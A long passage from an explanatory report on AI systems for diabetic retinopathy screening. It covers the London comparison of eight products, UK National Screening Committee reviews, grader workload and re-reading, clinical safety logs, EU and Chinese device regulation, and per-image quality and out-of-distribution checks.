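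Retinal pigmentation could affect performance across ethnic groups, because more pigment behind the retina makes a photograph darker and changes its contrast. Rudnicka and colleagues compare this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen less accurately on darker skin. But human graders found 3.4% of visits by Black patients ungradable, compared with 3.2% of those by white patients. Given the Black patients' ages, about 2.9% would be expected, so any effect of pigmentation on whether people can read the photographs appears small.

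Pigmentation alone also cannot explain why the systems differ so much from one another. Retmarker had its lowest sensitivity in Black patients and MONA had its lowest in white patients, although both read the same photographs. The networks must have learned to handle differences between the groups differently, which suggests that the cause is the training data or the choice of threshold.

Rudnicka and colleagues warn that systems developed mainly on white patients might not work equally well in other ethnic groups. If a developer's training photographs included no referable disease in people with darker retinas, the network would learn to recognise haemorrhages only against a lighter background and might miss some against a darker one. Commercial developers are unlikely to have left out a whole group so completely, but a milder imbalance could have a smaller effect of the same kind.

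Outsiders usually can't check whom the developers included in their training data. Medical Dialogues' *Evidence gaps remain for AI eye imaging devices approved for patient care* (2025) reports on a review of 36 approved AI devices for eye care, which found little transparency about these people's age, sex and ethnicity. The reviewers found no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes for 19% of the devices.

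### A reference standard that favours human graders

The London team compared the systems with primary graders, who read the photographs first. The comparison favours the graders because their decisions often become the reference standard. A more senior grader checks every visit where the primary grader finds retinopathy, but only 10% of visits where the primary grader finds none.

Suppose 1,000 people have referable disease and the primary grader wrongly finds no retinopathy in 50 of them. The 10% check would catch about five of these mistakes, and the other 45 people would be recorded as having no retinopathy. The primary grader's sensitivity would appear to be 950 out of 955, or 99.5%, when it was actually 95%. If a system correctly flagged all 1,000 people, 45 of its correct referrals would be counted as false alarms.

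The paper reports, subject to that bias, that all eight systems matched or outperformed primary graders on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. For proliferative disease, the graders' figure is 95.8%, and the systems' figures range from 95.8% to 99.5%. But the graders' figure counts only visits they called referable, while the systems' figures count visits flagged for any retinopathy.

For triage, the fairer comparison is with how often the primary grader saw any retinopathy, because a second grader then checks the photographs. Primary graders passed on 98.4% of proliferative cases and 99.4% of pre-proliferative cases in this way. Only EyeArt and NEC exceeded both figures. The other six systems fell short on at least one, mostly by one or two percentage points, and the bias in the reference standard could account for some or all of the shortfall. The data are therefore not enough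 to determine whether these six are as good as primary graders.

A panel of experts could reduce the bias by grading a random sample of the visits that both the primary grader and the systems had cleared. The Thai researchers did this with photographs on which the classifier and the graders agreed.

### The 17 companies that did not take part

The researchers invited 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit their software. Google and the makers of IDx-DR, RetCAD and iPredict were among the 17 that did not complete the study. Some companies that withdrew said they could not deliver the software in time or that it did not produce results specific to retinopathy. Others were not confident that their software would perform well on these photographs.

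The eight that stayed are therefore probably better than average, or at least better suited to this population. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Even among these eight, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 99%, so a programme has little reason to assume that an untested product would do as well as the better ones.

Fajtl and colleagues intend their platform to be reused as companies update their software, but setting up each product was slow. Companies took between 48 and 269 days to deliver working software, and checking it took another 101 days on average. Several had built their systems to run over the internet and struggled to make them work on the hospital's server. The team believes a secure cloud service would make later rounds quicker, which might also persuade more companies to take part.

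## The UK National Screening Committee's evidence requirements

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the National Health Service (NHS) in all four UK countries on screening. Since 2019 it has twice considered whether software should take over part of the grading in England. People would still read every photograph the software flagged, so the committee needs evidence of how well people and software would work together, as well as accuracy figures like those from North East London.

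### Where the software would go

In England, a primary grader reads the photographs from every visit. A secondary grader then reads the photographs from visits where the primary grader found background or pre-proliferative retinopathy or maculopathy, without seeing the first grade. The secondary grader also reads those from a random 10% of the visits where the primary grader found nothing. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both grades, decides.

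According to the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review, photographs that show proliferative disease or are ungradable skip the secondary grader and go straight to a referral outcome grader. NHS England's *Diabetic Eye Screening pathway overviews* lists the options at that point, which include the hospital eye service, closer surveillance and a slit-lamp examination.

Software could replace the primary grader, and the secondary grader would then read the visits it flags. It could instead filter visits before the primary grader, who would read only the flagged ones and pass the abnormal ones to the secondary grader, as now. In both roles, patients whom the software clears return to routine screening, and a person checks only a sample of their photographs.

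Replacing the primary grader with software also changes how disagreements are resolved. At present, if the primary grader sees referable disease and the secondary grader does not, the case goes to arbitration. In the pathway Macdonald and colleagues describe, a secondary grader who disagrees with the software's positive result can clear the patient without arbitration.

### The 2021 review and the EyeArt study

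The UK National Screening Committee considered the change in June 2021. Its external reviewers, Zhelev and colleagues, found good-quality UK accuracy studies for only three systems: EyeArt 2.1, RetmarkerSR and Scotland's iGradingM. They found no randomised trial that compared patients' outcomes with and without the software. The five cost studies dated from 2007 to 2017 and covered older products.

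Macdonald and colleagues recall that that review found enough evidence to consider some systems safe and better value than manual grading, whereas the 2026 reviewers emphasise that the evidence was too limited for widespread use. Both accounts can be right, because a product may be accurate enough to try before anyone knows how it would affect a national programme.

In *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Heydon, Egan and colleagues ran EyeArt 2.1 on photographs from 30,405 consecutive visits to three English screening programmes, in North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire. They kept every photograph, including poor ones, and compared the software's results with each programme's final human grade. The software's results did not affect patients' care.

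| Final human grade | Visits | Flagged by EyeArt | Cleared by EyeArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy (R0M0) | 21,312 | 6,841 (32%) | 14,471 |
| Background retinopathy only (R1M0) | 6,891 | 6,143 (89%) | 748 |
| Background retinopathy with maculopathy (R1M1) | 1,001 | 984 (98%) | 17 |
| Pre-proliferative (R2) | 290 | 290 (100%) | 0 |
| Proliferative (R3) | 172 | 172 (100%) | 0 |
| Ungradable | 739 | 661 (89%) | 78 |

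EyeArt's published sensitivity of 95.7% counts ungradable photographs as cases the software should flag. Without those photographs, its sensitivity was 98.8%. EyeArt flagged all 462 visits with pre-proliferative or proliferative disease, although with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

EyeArt's performance varied somewhat between the programmes, flagging 93% of background retinopathy in South East London and 84% in Gloucestershire. Patients in Gloucestershire were older and more often white, but the programmes also had different cameras and graders, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

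In the study that Heydon and colleagues call prospective, staff brought the photographs to a hospital server on encrypted disks, so the study did not test whether the software could exchange results with the programmes' own systems. As in the later London study, nobody had re-read most of the photographs that primary graders cleared, which weakened the reference standard.

The figures give a rough idea of the grading work in each role, assuming that people re-read 10% of the visits the software clears.

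| Human readings per 10,000 visits | Current pathway | Software replaces primary grader | Software as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary grader | 10,000 | 0 | About 5,500 |
| Secondary grader | 4,000–5,000 | About 5,500 | Roughly 3,000 |
| Arbitration grader | About 1,000 | Few | Up to 1,000 |

Replacing the primary grader with software saves more work but gives the more senior graders slightly more to read. Heydon and colleagues expected no increase because the software flagged about half of all visits, similar to the share secondary graders already receive, but their comparison leaves out the re-read sample.

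They also cite an estimated saving of £0.5 million per 100,000 visits. The estimate comes from an economic model published in 2016, which assessed an older version of EyeArt. In that model, the software cost less than manual grading but produced fewer correct results, mainly because of false alarms.

### Three kinds of study

In 2025, Macdonald and colleagues set out the committee's approach to new evidence. The committee judges screening programmes against 20 criteria, and a change of grader mainly affects the criteria on accuracy, clinical impact, ethics, cost and implementation. Macdonald and colleagues describe three kinds of study that together could justify using a system.

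| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on stored photographs | Accuracy compared with human graders, differences between patient groups, and how several products perform on the same patients | How graders react, or whether the software works with live systems |
| Silent trial alongside normal care | Accuracy on current patients and cameras, technical failures and running costs | Effects on graders' decisions or on patients |
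| Study in which staff act on the results | Accuracy of the whole pathway, workload, referrals and attendance | Effects on sight, unless it is very large and long |

A retrospective study is the cheapest of the three and puts no patient at risk. Macdonald and colleagues want it to include everyone screened over a set period, because adding extra cases of disease makes specificity and cost hard to estimate. The human grades used for comparison should come from routine work, since graders may perform differently when they know they are taking part in a test.

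A silent trial, or shadow deployment, can reveal problems that do not appear on a research server. Grading software in England comes from two suppliers, and a new system would have to exchange photographs and results with both. Macdonald and colleagues suggest a shared technical interface so that products would not each need their own connection.

Researchers can measure how graders' behaviour changes only in a study where the software's results are acted on. They could randomly assign patients or whole screening centres to grading with or without software. In a stepped-wedge trial, every centre eventually adopts the software, but at different times, and researchers compare the centres that have switched with those still waiting. This design suits a national programme because the software can go straight into general use if the trial succeeds. A before-and-after comparison is easier, but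 other changes over the same months can distort it.

Macdonald and colleagues do not require a trial that measures blindness. Doctors already know much about how each grade of retinopathy progresses, so researchers can estimate the effect on sight from the pathway's accuracy and referrals. The 2026 reviewers similarly accept comparisons of accuracy as a possible compromise, since few cases of sight-threatening disease go undetected in the UK and sight loss develops slowly. But the estimate has to use the accuracy of the whole pathway, and most of the published studies measured software and graders separately.

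### The March 2026 review

After a new proposal in 2024, the committee commissioned a second external review. The reviewers found 72 relevant articles on accuracy and focused on seven studies that compared commercial software with human graders in the UK or similar countries. In the 25 comparisons from these studies, the software's sensitivity was higher than the graders' in ten, similar in six and lower in nine. Its specificity was lower in 12 of the 17 comparisons that reported it.

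EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC stood out among the systems that met the accuracy criteria. In the London comparison, their overall sensitivity for referable disease matched or exceeded the primary graders' 94.6%, and it remained high across age and ethnic groups. All three raise many false alarms, so the reviewers suggest using them as a filter or measuring how secondary graders cope with the extra visits.

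This finding supports a trial more strongly than immediate adoption. The reviewers compared the software's sensitivity in each group with that of human graders, whose sensitivity fell to 92.1% in one age group. Their ratings covered ethnicity and age, but a specification for the English programme, which experts and other interested groups agreed in 2025, also requires adequate performance across sexes and types of diabetes.

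The sensitivities in the comparison also exclude ungradable photographs, which EyeCheckup often cleared. EyeArt has the strongest case of the three because it flagged nearly all the ungradable photographs in London, and an earlier version did well in Heydon's three programmes.

Evidence on clinical impact was much weaker. The reviewers found no randomised trial in the UK or a similar country, only four before-and-after studies from the US and Spain. Three of the US reports found that more patients got tested. Before a rural clinic in Maine introduced the software, for example, its patients had slightly lower odds of being screened than those at a comparison clinic (odds ratio 0.86). Afterwards, their odds were much higher (2.82). The software probably would not produce this gain in England, where the programme already invites everyone eligible and would use the software only for grading.

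A newer randomised trial has the same limitation for the UK. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), which took part in the trial, reports in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) that attendance at specialist follow-up almost doubled. The trial had 2,378 participants at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, according to a Chinese news report, 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026). Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the software group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group.

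Part of the benefit may have come from giving people the result and advice face to face, while others waited weeks for a phone call. English patients would still wait for a human grader to check a positive result.

The reviewers looked only for UK cost studies published since 2020 and found none. They excluded five studies from Brazil, China and the US. The older UK estimates do not show whether current software would save money, because wages, licence fees and the software's accuracy have all changed.

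The reviewers proposed an in-service evaluation, in which a programme uses the software on real patients while researchers measure the effects. It would report accuracy by centre and patient group, and track grading times, referrals, costs and technical failures. An eight-member patient panel also wanted pilots in other parts of the country and clear information for people attending screening. The committee already has experience of in-service evaluation. *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (UK National Screening Committee, 2026) records its support for continuing such an evaluation of newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency, a rare immune disorder.

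In May 2026 the committee opened a consultation on the review, with a deadline of 3 August. It confirmed in *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026) that it did not then recommend automated grading and would consider the responses before updating its position. In late July, before the consultation closed, its recommendation page, *Diabetic retinopathy*, still showed no decision on the proposal, but the committee may have made one since.

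### How graders react to the software

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on earlier information. A secondary grader who knows the software has flagged a patient may see disease in a doubtful photograph. After hundreds of false alarms, the same grader might instead start to dismiss the software's warnings.

Hiding the software's result from secondary graders would help, as hiding the primary grader's result does now. But if the software replaced the primary grader, it would have cleared only about 9% of the visits in the secondary grader's queue, so secondary graders could guess that it had flagged almost everything they saw.

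The most relevant evidence comes from the Spanish study in the 2026 review, in which four general practitioners at the University Hospital of Navarre graded photographs and sent doubtful cases to an ophthalmologist. From July 2020, they saw the software's advice before making their own decision. One referred only 23% of the patients the software recommended referring, while another referred 87%. Nobody recorded what the same doctors would have decided without the advice, so these figures do not measure anchoring. But they suggest that the software's effect can depend heavily on who uses it.

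After the change, the general practitioners sent 13% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist for grading, but the share of screened patients called for an eye examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. The reviewers interpreted the rise as a sign of better selection. It could also reflect a change in the patients, especially as the pandemic came between the two periods. In England, a rise of that size would mean about 16,000 more examinations per million people screened, which would be worthwhile only if the extra examinations found enough serious disease.

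Heydon's figures show how much graders' reactions could matter. Among the visits EyeArt flagged, 1,446 had referable disease and 12,984 had gradable photographs but no referable disease. If frequent false alarms caused secondary graders to miss an extra 2% of the referable cases, 29 more patients would go home with undetected referable disease, compared with the 17 cases the software missed. If graders instead trusted the software too much and referred an extra 2% of the patients without referable disease, about 260 more people would go on to the referral outcome grader.

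Software that reports only "disease" or "no disease" could also delay urgent referrals. At present, a primary grader who recognises proliferative disease can send the case straight to the referral outcome grader. Unless the software also identified urgent cases, it would put these patients in the same queue as thousands with healthy eyes.

### Re-reading the photographs that the software clears

A secondary grader would re-read a random 10% of the visits that the software cleared, the same share as for human primary graders. Nobody would look at the photographs from the other 90%, including those in which the software had missed disease. Most disease that a primary grader misses already gets no second reading, but different graders make different mistakes, whereas software can repeat the same mistake at every centre that uses it.

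Macdonald and colleagues suggest raising the 10%, temporarily or permanently, as programmes do for trainees and for graders who don't meet the required standard. At EyeArt's rates in Heydon's study, the software would clear about 50,400 of every 100,000 visits, including 56 with maculopathy. The table assumes that the person re-reading the photographs recognises all the disease.

| Share re-read | Extra readings | Missed maculopathy found, of 56 | Chance of finding none of five missed proliferative cases |
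|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,040 | 6 | 59% |
| 25% | 12,600 | 14 | 24% |
| 50% | 25,200 | 28 | 3% |
| 100% | 50,400 | 56 | 0% |

The last column comes from a simple rule. If a programme re-reads a share $s$ of the cleared visits, the chance that its sample contains none of $k$ missed cases is about

$$(1-s)^k$$

Re-reading a 10% sample of visits would give only weak reassurance about the rarest and most dangerous disease, even after 100,000 visits. Re-reading half the visits for the first few months would be a reasonable precaution, but continuing indefinitely would use up much of the saving. Finding each extra case of maculopathy takes about 900 readings. Programmes could find more disease per reading by selecting older patients or visits with scores close to the threshold, but they would still need a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate fairly.

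Heydon and colleagues expected a 10% sample to produce about 50 disagreements for arbitration per 30,000 visits. This looks too high, because they applied EyeArt's 1.7% miss rate for maculopathy to everyone in the sample, but only 0.6% of the visits it cleared had maculopathy or ungradable photographs. The 0.6% figure would give about 10 disagreements, plus any in which the secondary grader saw disease that was not there. The 2026 reviewers want to use such disagreements to study the software's mistakes, and a 10% sample may supply too few.

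### The safety case and the hazard log

Two NHS standards on clinical risk cover health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the product into use. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could harm patients and how it controls those hazards, and write a clinical safety case report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

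An entry for retinal software might look like this, using the results for EyeArt 2.1.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives a clear result for photographs that are too poor to grade |
| Possible causes | Cataract, small pupils or a dirty lens, combined with a lenient quality check |
| Possible harm | The patient misses a slit-lamp examination, and untreated disease damages their sight before the next visit |
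| Likelihood | 78 of 739 ungradable visits, or about 260 per 100,000 people screened |
| Manufacturer's controls | A separate quality check, tested on photographs that human graders rejected |
| Health service's controls | Human grading for patients with poor eyesight; a way for the photographer to mark poor photographs; re-reading of a random sample |
| Remaining risk | A 10% sample would find about 26 of the 260, so the other controls must deal with most of them |

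The health service cannot simply copy the manufacturer's log, because the manufacturer may assume that photographers use eye drops, or that someone re-reads a share of the cleared visits. The service has to check that this happens in its own clinics. Both organisations would need to review the entry after a software update or a change of camera, since either could affect how often the software clears an unreadable photograph.

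## European and Chinese device law

All eight systems in the London study had the CE mark that a product needs to be sold in the European Union, but their sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 84% to 99%. EU law allows this range because it requires each manufacturer to justify its own performance claims rather than meet a fixed threshold. China also has a general device law, but its regulator has added guidance for deep-learning software and a standard for retinopathy photographs.

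### Class IIa or class IIb

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers devices from bandages to pacemakers. The Irish regulator, HPRA, explains in *Qualification and classification of medical devices* that the MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III.

Rule 11 of the MDR, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

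Read literally, Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation might put retinal software in class III, because a missed case can cause permanent loss of sight. The usual reading puts it in a lower class. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents all the member states, classifies software by how doctors use the result and how serious the condition is.

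| Use of the result | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To diagnose or treat | IIa | IIb | III |
| To guide the next step in care | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| As background information | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Retinopathy fits the middle column, which includes conditions where timely treatment prevents lasting harm. A system that picks out people for further examination would then be in class IIa, and one that diagnoses retinopathy without a clinician would be in class IIb. The class depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the intended use, so the same network could be in either. The guidance is not legally binding. The group revised it in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025).

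### What a notified body examines

A manufacturer can certify most class I devices itself, but a notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has designated for this work. They audit the manufacturer's quality system and review technical files, which cover the intended use, design, software tests, risk management, instructions and clinical evidence. They normally review the manufacturer's tests and do not run the classifier on their own photographs.

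A device's class affects how many technical files the notified body reads. Before certification, it must assess at least one representative device in each category for class IIa, and one in each generic device group, a narrower grouping, for class IIb. A company with a single retinal product will have that product's file examined either way, but a large company with many class IIa products might not have its retinal file examined at first. The notified body then audits the company at least once a year, and a certificate lasts for up to five years.

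Some CE marks predate these rules. Verily obtained one for Google's classifier in 2018, under an older directive. Manufacturers may keep selling many such products until the end of 2028 if they applied in time for certification under the MDR and do not significantly change the design or intended use. A hospital therefore needs to check which law a product's certificate falls under.

### Clinical evaluation and follow-up

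In a clinical evaluation, the manufacturer defines the intended patients and the expected benefit, and sets criteria for judging whether the benefit outweighs the risk. It then collects published and unpublished data, assesses their quality, and runs new studies to fill any gaps. The MDR requires the manufacturer to justify the amount of evidence but, like the US special controls, sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or number of patients with disease.

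A manufacturer may rely on data from another device if it can show that the two are equivalent, which includes having similar software algorithms. This is a weak test for neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks trained in the same way can perform differently on images from an unfamiliar camera. Networks from two companies could differ much more, even if their descriptions are similar.

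After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must collect data on its safety and performance. This normally includes clinical follow-up, although a manufacturer can argue that its product doesn't need any. The manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report, at least every year for class IIb devices and every two years for class IIa. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for the most serious ones.

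That deadline helps little when the software misses retinopathy. A patient who is wrongly cleared may notice nothing for a year or more, and the clinic that eventually finds the disease may not know that software read the earlier photographs. Unless someone checks a sample of the cleared patients, the manufacturer may never hear of the mistake.

Outsiders see little of this evidence. The MDR protects commercially confidential information and requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Makers of class IIa and IIb retinal systems can choose whether to publish their studies. This may help explain why some approved AI devices for eye care have no peer-reviewed evidence.

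### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. A medical device that is an AI system, or relies on one as a safety component, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Retinal software in class IIa or IIb therefore counts as high-risk.

| Duty under the AI Act | Meaning for a retinal system |
|---|---|
| Data governance | Training and test photographs must be relevant to the intended patients and clinics and sufficiently representative of them; the company must look for biases and try to correct them |
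| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy must be "appropriate" and stay consistent throughout the product's life; the instructions must state the accuracy figures |
| Human oversight | Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, overrule it and stop it |
| Logging | The software must automatically record events that help people trace faults and monitor its use |
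| Monitoring | The company must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the product is in use |

The AI Act's clearest additions to the MDR are its duties on representative data and logging, since the MDR already requires risk management and follow-up. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not set a numerical minimum either.

Human oversight is hardest to arrange in clinics without a trained grader, where automated screening is most useful. A nurse there may be able to stop the system or refer a worried patient, but usually cannot tell that it has missed a haemorrhage. A remote specialist who reads a sample of photographs would be better at detecting missed disease, but too late to change the result the patient receives on the day.

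To test for bias, a company may need to know patients' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows companies to use such data exceptionally, under six conditions. For example, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The amendment also extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals. A hospital could therefore compare a product's accuracy across ethnic groups itself, without sending the records to the manufacturer, although this provision does not require it to do so.

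### The position in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the July amendment postponed them by a year because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess products were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

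| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together without duplicate work |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decisions on which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 28 January 2028 | Applications for AI Act designation from notified bodies that already assess devices |
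| 2 August 2028 | Start of the high-risk duties for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Companies won't need a separate AI certificate, because the notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the device assessment.

A company that sells at least one unit of a device model in the EU before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption has no end date for systems intended for private clinics, but the 2030 deadline applies to those intended for public authorities, which could include systems made for a public screening programme.

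The exemption spares companies from repeating work on established products, but it also discourages them from changing those products. For example, a company might be able to retrain its classifier to find more disease in older patients. If retraining counted as a significant design change, the company would have to meet the full set of duties for the improved version, but could keep selling the weaker one without doing so.

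Medical devices may also leave this part of the Act. The Act lists products in two sections of an annex. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk duties directly, while for those in Section B lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the product's own law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025 to simplify device law, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. The July 2026 amendment moved only machinery, so medical devices remain in Section A.

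The proposal is still before the European Parliament, whose public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text and made some changes. The full Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a final version.

The argument for moving devices to Section B is that manufacturers would deal with one law instead of two that both cover risk management, documentation and monitoring. But the July amendment already gives the Commission a way to remove duplicate duties, and its preamble describes the AI Act as complementing product law by covering risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Moving devices before device law contained equivalent rules would leave a gap in the coverage of those risks.

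CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants more guidance for industry within the existing framework and argues that the legislation should stay stable. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so its warning about reducing them warrants some caution.

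The reform could also affect the risk class. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend the part of the MDR that contains the classification rules. If any retinal software moved down to class I, it would no longer need a notified body and would therefore stop counting as high-risk under the AI Act.

### China's guidance for deep-learning software

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Its 2017 catalogue puts diagnostic software in class III, the highest, if it automatically identifies lesions and gives a clear diagnostic prompt. Software that only offers suggestions is in class II.

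In 2020, the NMPA approved retinopathy software from Airdoc, one of the companies in the Veterans Affairs comparison. In *糖尿病视网膜病变眼底图像辅助诊断软件的NMPA注册经验*, Airdoc employees Zhao, Cao and Chen (2021) describe an application process that took two and a half years. More recent products cover several eye diseases. CCFDIE's *Auxiliary Diagnosis Software for Fundus Images of Fundus Lesions Approved for Marketing* (2025) reports the approval of one such product from Visionary Intelligence. The software has separate modules for checking image quality and recognising disease.

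*深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, issued by the Chinese regulator's review centre in 2019, sets out what the centre looks for in deep-learning software that helps clinicians make decisions. It covers all diseases and concentrates on data quality, how well the algorithm works on new data, and clinical risk. Broader guidance on AI devices followed in 2022, so a company applying today would not rely on the 2019 document alone.

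The preferred clinical trial compares the software with a similar product or a clinical reference standard, and tests whether any shortfall in performance is within a set margin. The company chooses the margin and must justify it on clinical grounds. If neither comparison is feasible, the company can instead test whether doctors do better with the software than without it. Sensitivity and specificity are the usual measures, but the review points set no target for either.

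In China, the trial hospitals should not be the main sources of the training data, and the company should run the trial at as many hospitals as it can, spread widely across the country. These provisions are more specific than those in the MDR, and they directly address the loss of accuracy that researchers have found when classifiers move to new sites. The company must also specify which cameras or technical characteristics the software supports. Makers of imported software must consider whether differences in patients or medical practice could affect its performance in China.

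The NMPA regulates the camera separately, as a class II device. Its guidance for fundus cameras, *眼底照相机注册技术审查指导原则* (2020), normally requires separate registrations for hand-held and desktop models, and for models with LED and xenon flashes. A classifier's maker could use the same divisions to plan its tests, since a different flash or a hand-held body may well change the photographs.

China also has a standard, YY/T 1949-2024, that gives dataset makers quality requirements and test methods for colour fundus photographs of diabetic retinopathy. *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械数据集专用要求*, an article explaining the standard, describes it as the country's first quality standard for AI datasets in a particular disease. Good datasets make test results more trustworthy, but a classifier can still perform badly on them.

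### When does an update need a new review?

Under the Chinese review points, a change to the algorithm is a major update. If the company only adds training data, the update is major when the difference in performance from the registered version on the same test set is statistically significant, and minor otherwise.

This rule is clear, but it depends heavily on the size of the test set. Suppose an update misses $b$ diseased patients whom the old version found, and finds $c$ whom the old version missed. A standard test of the difference is

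$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. In this invented example, the update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 86%.

| Diseased patients in the test set | Newly missed | Newly found | $z$ | Type of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 | Minor |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 3.7 | Major |

The loss for patients is the same in both rows, but the company with the smaller test set could treat its update as minor. A better rule would require the company to show that sensitivity had not fallen by more than, say, two percentage points. A small test set would then make it harder to avoid a full review.

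### Should the law set a minimum?

The strongest argument for a numerical minimum is that it protects patients whose clinic cannot judge the evidence. A national programme can commission a study like London's, but a small practice usually has only the CE mark and the manufacturer's brochure. A minimum could also make products easier to compare, if the law also fixed the referral cut-off, the reference standard and the handling of ungradable photographs. The European Commission could set such a minimum under the MDR, which already allows it to adopt common specifications for a type of device where existing standards are not enough.

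A sensitivity minimum is not much use on its own, because a company can meet it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms, as RetCAD's results in Karlsburg showed. The law would therefore also need a specificity minimum, and the right values for the two depend on whether positive results go to a grader or straight to a specialist.

A legal minimum for sensitivity could also block software that would find more disease than existing screening does. In a region where 1,000 people have referable disease, graders with a sensitivity of 95% who can reach only 40% of people would find 380 cases. Software with a sensitivity of 80% that reached 70% of people would find 560, but a minimum of 85% would block it. This argument fails where a good programme already reaches nearly everyone, as in England, because the software would replace more sensitive graders.

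Choosing the numbers is even harder for products that detect several diseases. If software checked for five diseases with 95% specificity for each, and its false alarms were independent, about 23% of healthy people would get at least one.

These objections apply to a single minimum for every product, but much less to a minimum for a defined use. A programme knows its referral threshold, its cameras and who will read the positive results, so it can choose figures that make sense together, as England has done for its human graders. Clinics outside such a programme would still depend on the regulator. For them, a legal minimum for detecting proliferative disease would be easier to defend than one for all referable disease, because missing many of the most urgent cases would be unacceptable in almost any use of the software.

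Whoever sets the minimum sensitivity must also decide what evidence is enough to show that a product meets it. If a trial had 100 people with disease and the observed sensitivity only had to reach 85%, a product with a true sensitivity of 82% would pass about one time in four. Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 85% would stop nearly all such products. But a product with a true sensitivity of 90% would then need a trial with about 360 people with disease to have an 80% chance of passing. At a prevalence of 12%, that means recruiting about 3,000 participants.

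## Checking each image while the system runs

A trial measures a screening system's average accuracy but cannot show whether the system is right about a particular photograph. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) that a model's accuracy can fall after its inputs change while ordinary computer measures, such as memory use, stay normal. A system can reduce this risk by checking every photograph and handing doubtful ones to a person, as IDx-DR does when it reports insufficient image quality.

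### Three checks on one photograph

The first check is for image quality. Developers train a second network on photographs that people have labelled gradable or ungradable. This network scores each new photograph, and the system rejects those that score below a limit. In a Spanish system, NaIA-RD, a photograph passes if at least 80% of the back of the eye is visible. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the paper on NaIA-RD, explains that without such a check, the disease classifier may find no lesions in a photograph where the retina is barely visible and return a negative result. A single haemorrhage in an equally poor photograph still produces a positive result, so a positive result from a poor photograph may be worth acting on, but a negative one is not.

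Some filters, such as the one in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms*, separate unusable photographs from medium-quality ones, which need more careful reading. Quality classifiers can also score the same photographs differently. For *The German National Cohort*, researchers ran four classifiers on 203,493 photographs and compared their scores with those of five experts on 100 photographs. The correlations were 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.54, where 1 would mean that the software and the experts ranked the photographs identically. A clinic that switched classifiers might therefore refuse different patients.

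The second check is an out-of-distribution detector, which looks for photographs unlike those in the training set. One of the disease classifier's last layers turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features. For a new photograph with features $z$, the detector finds the $k$ training photographs with the most similar features, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and averages the distances:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-\cos(z, z_i)\bigr)$$

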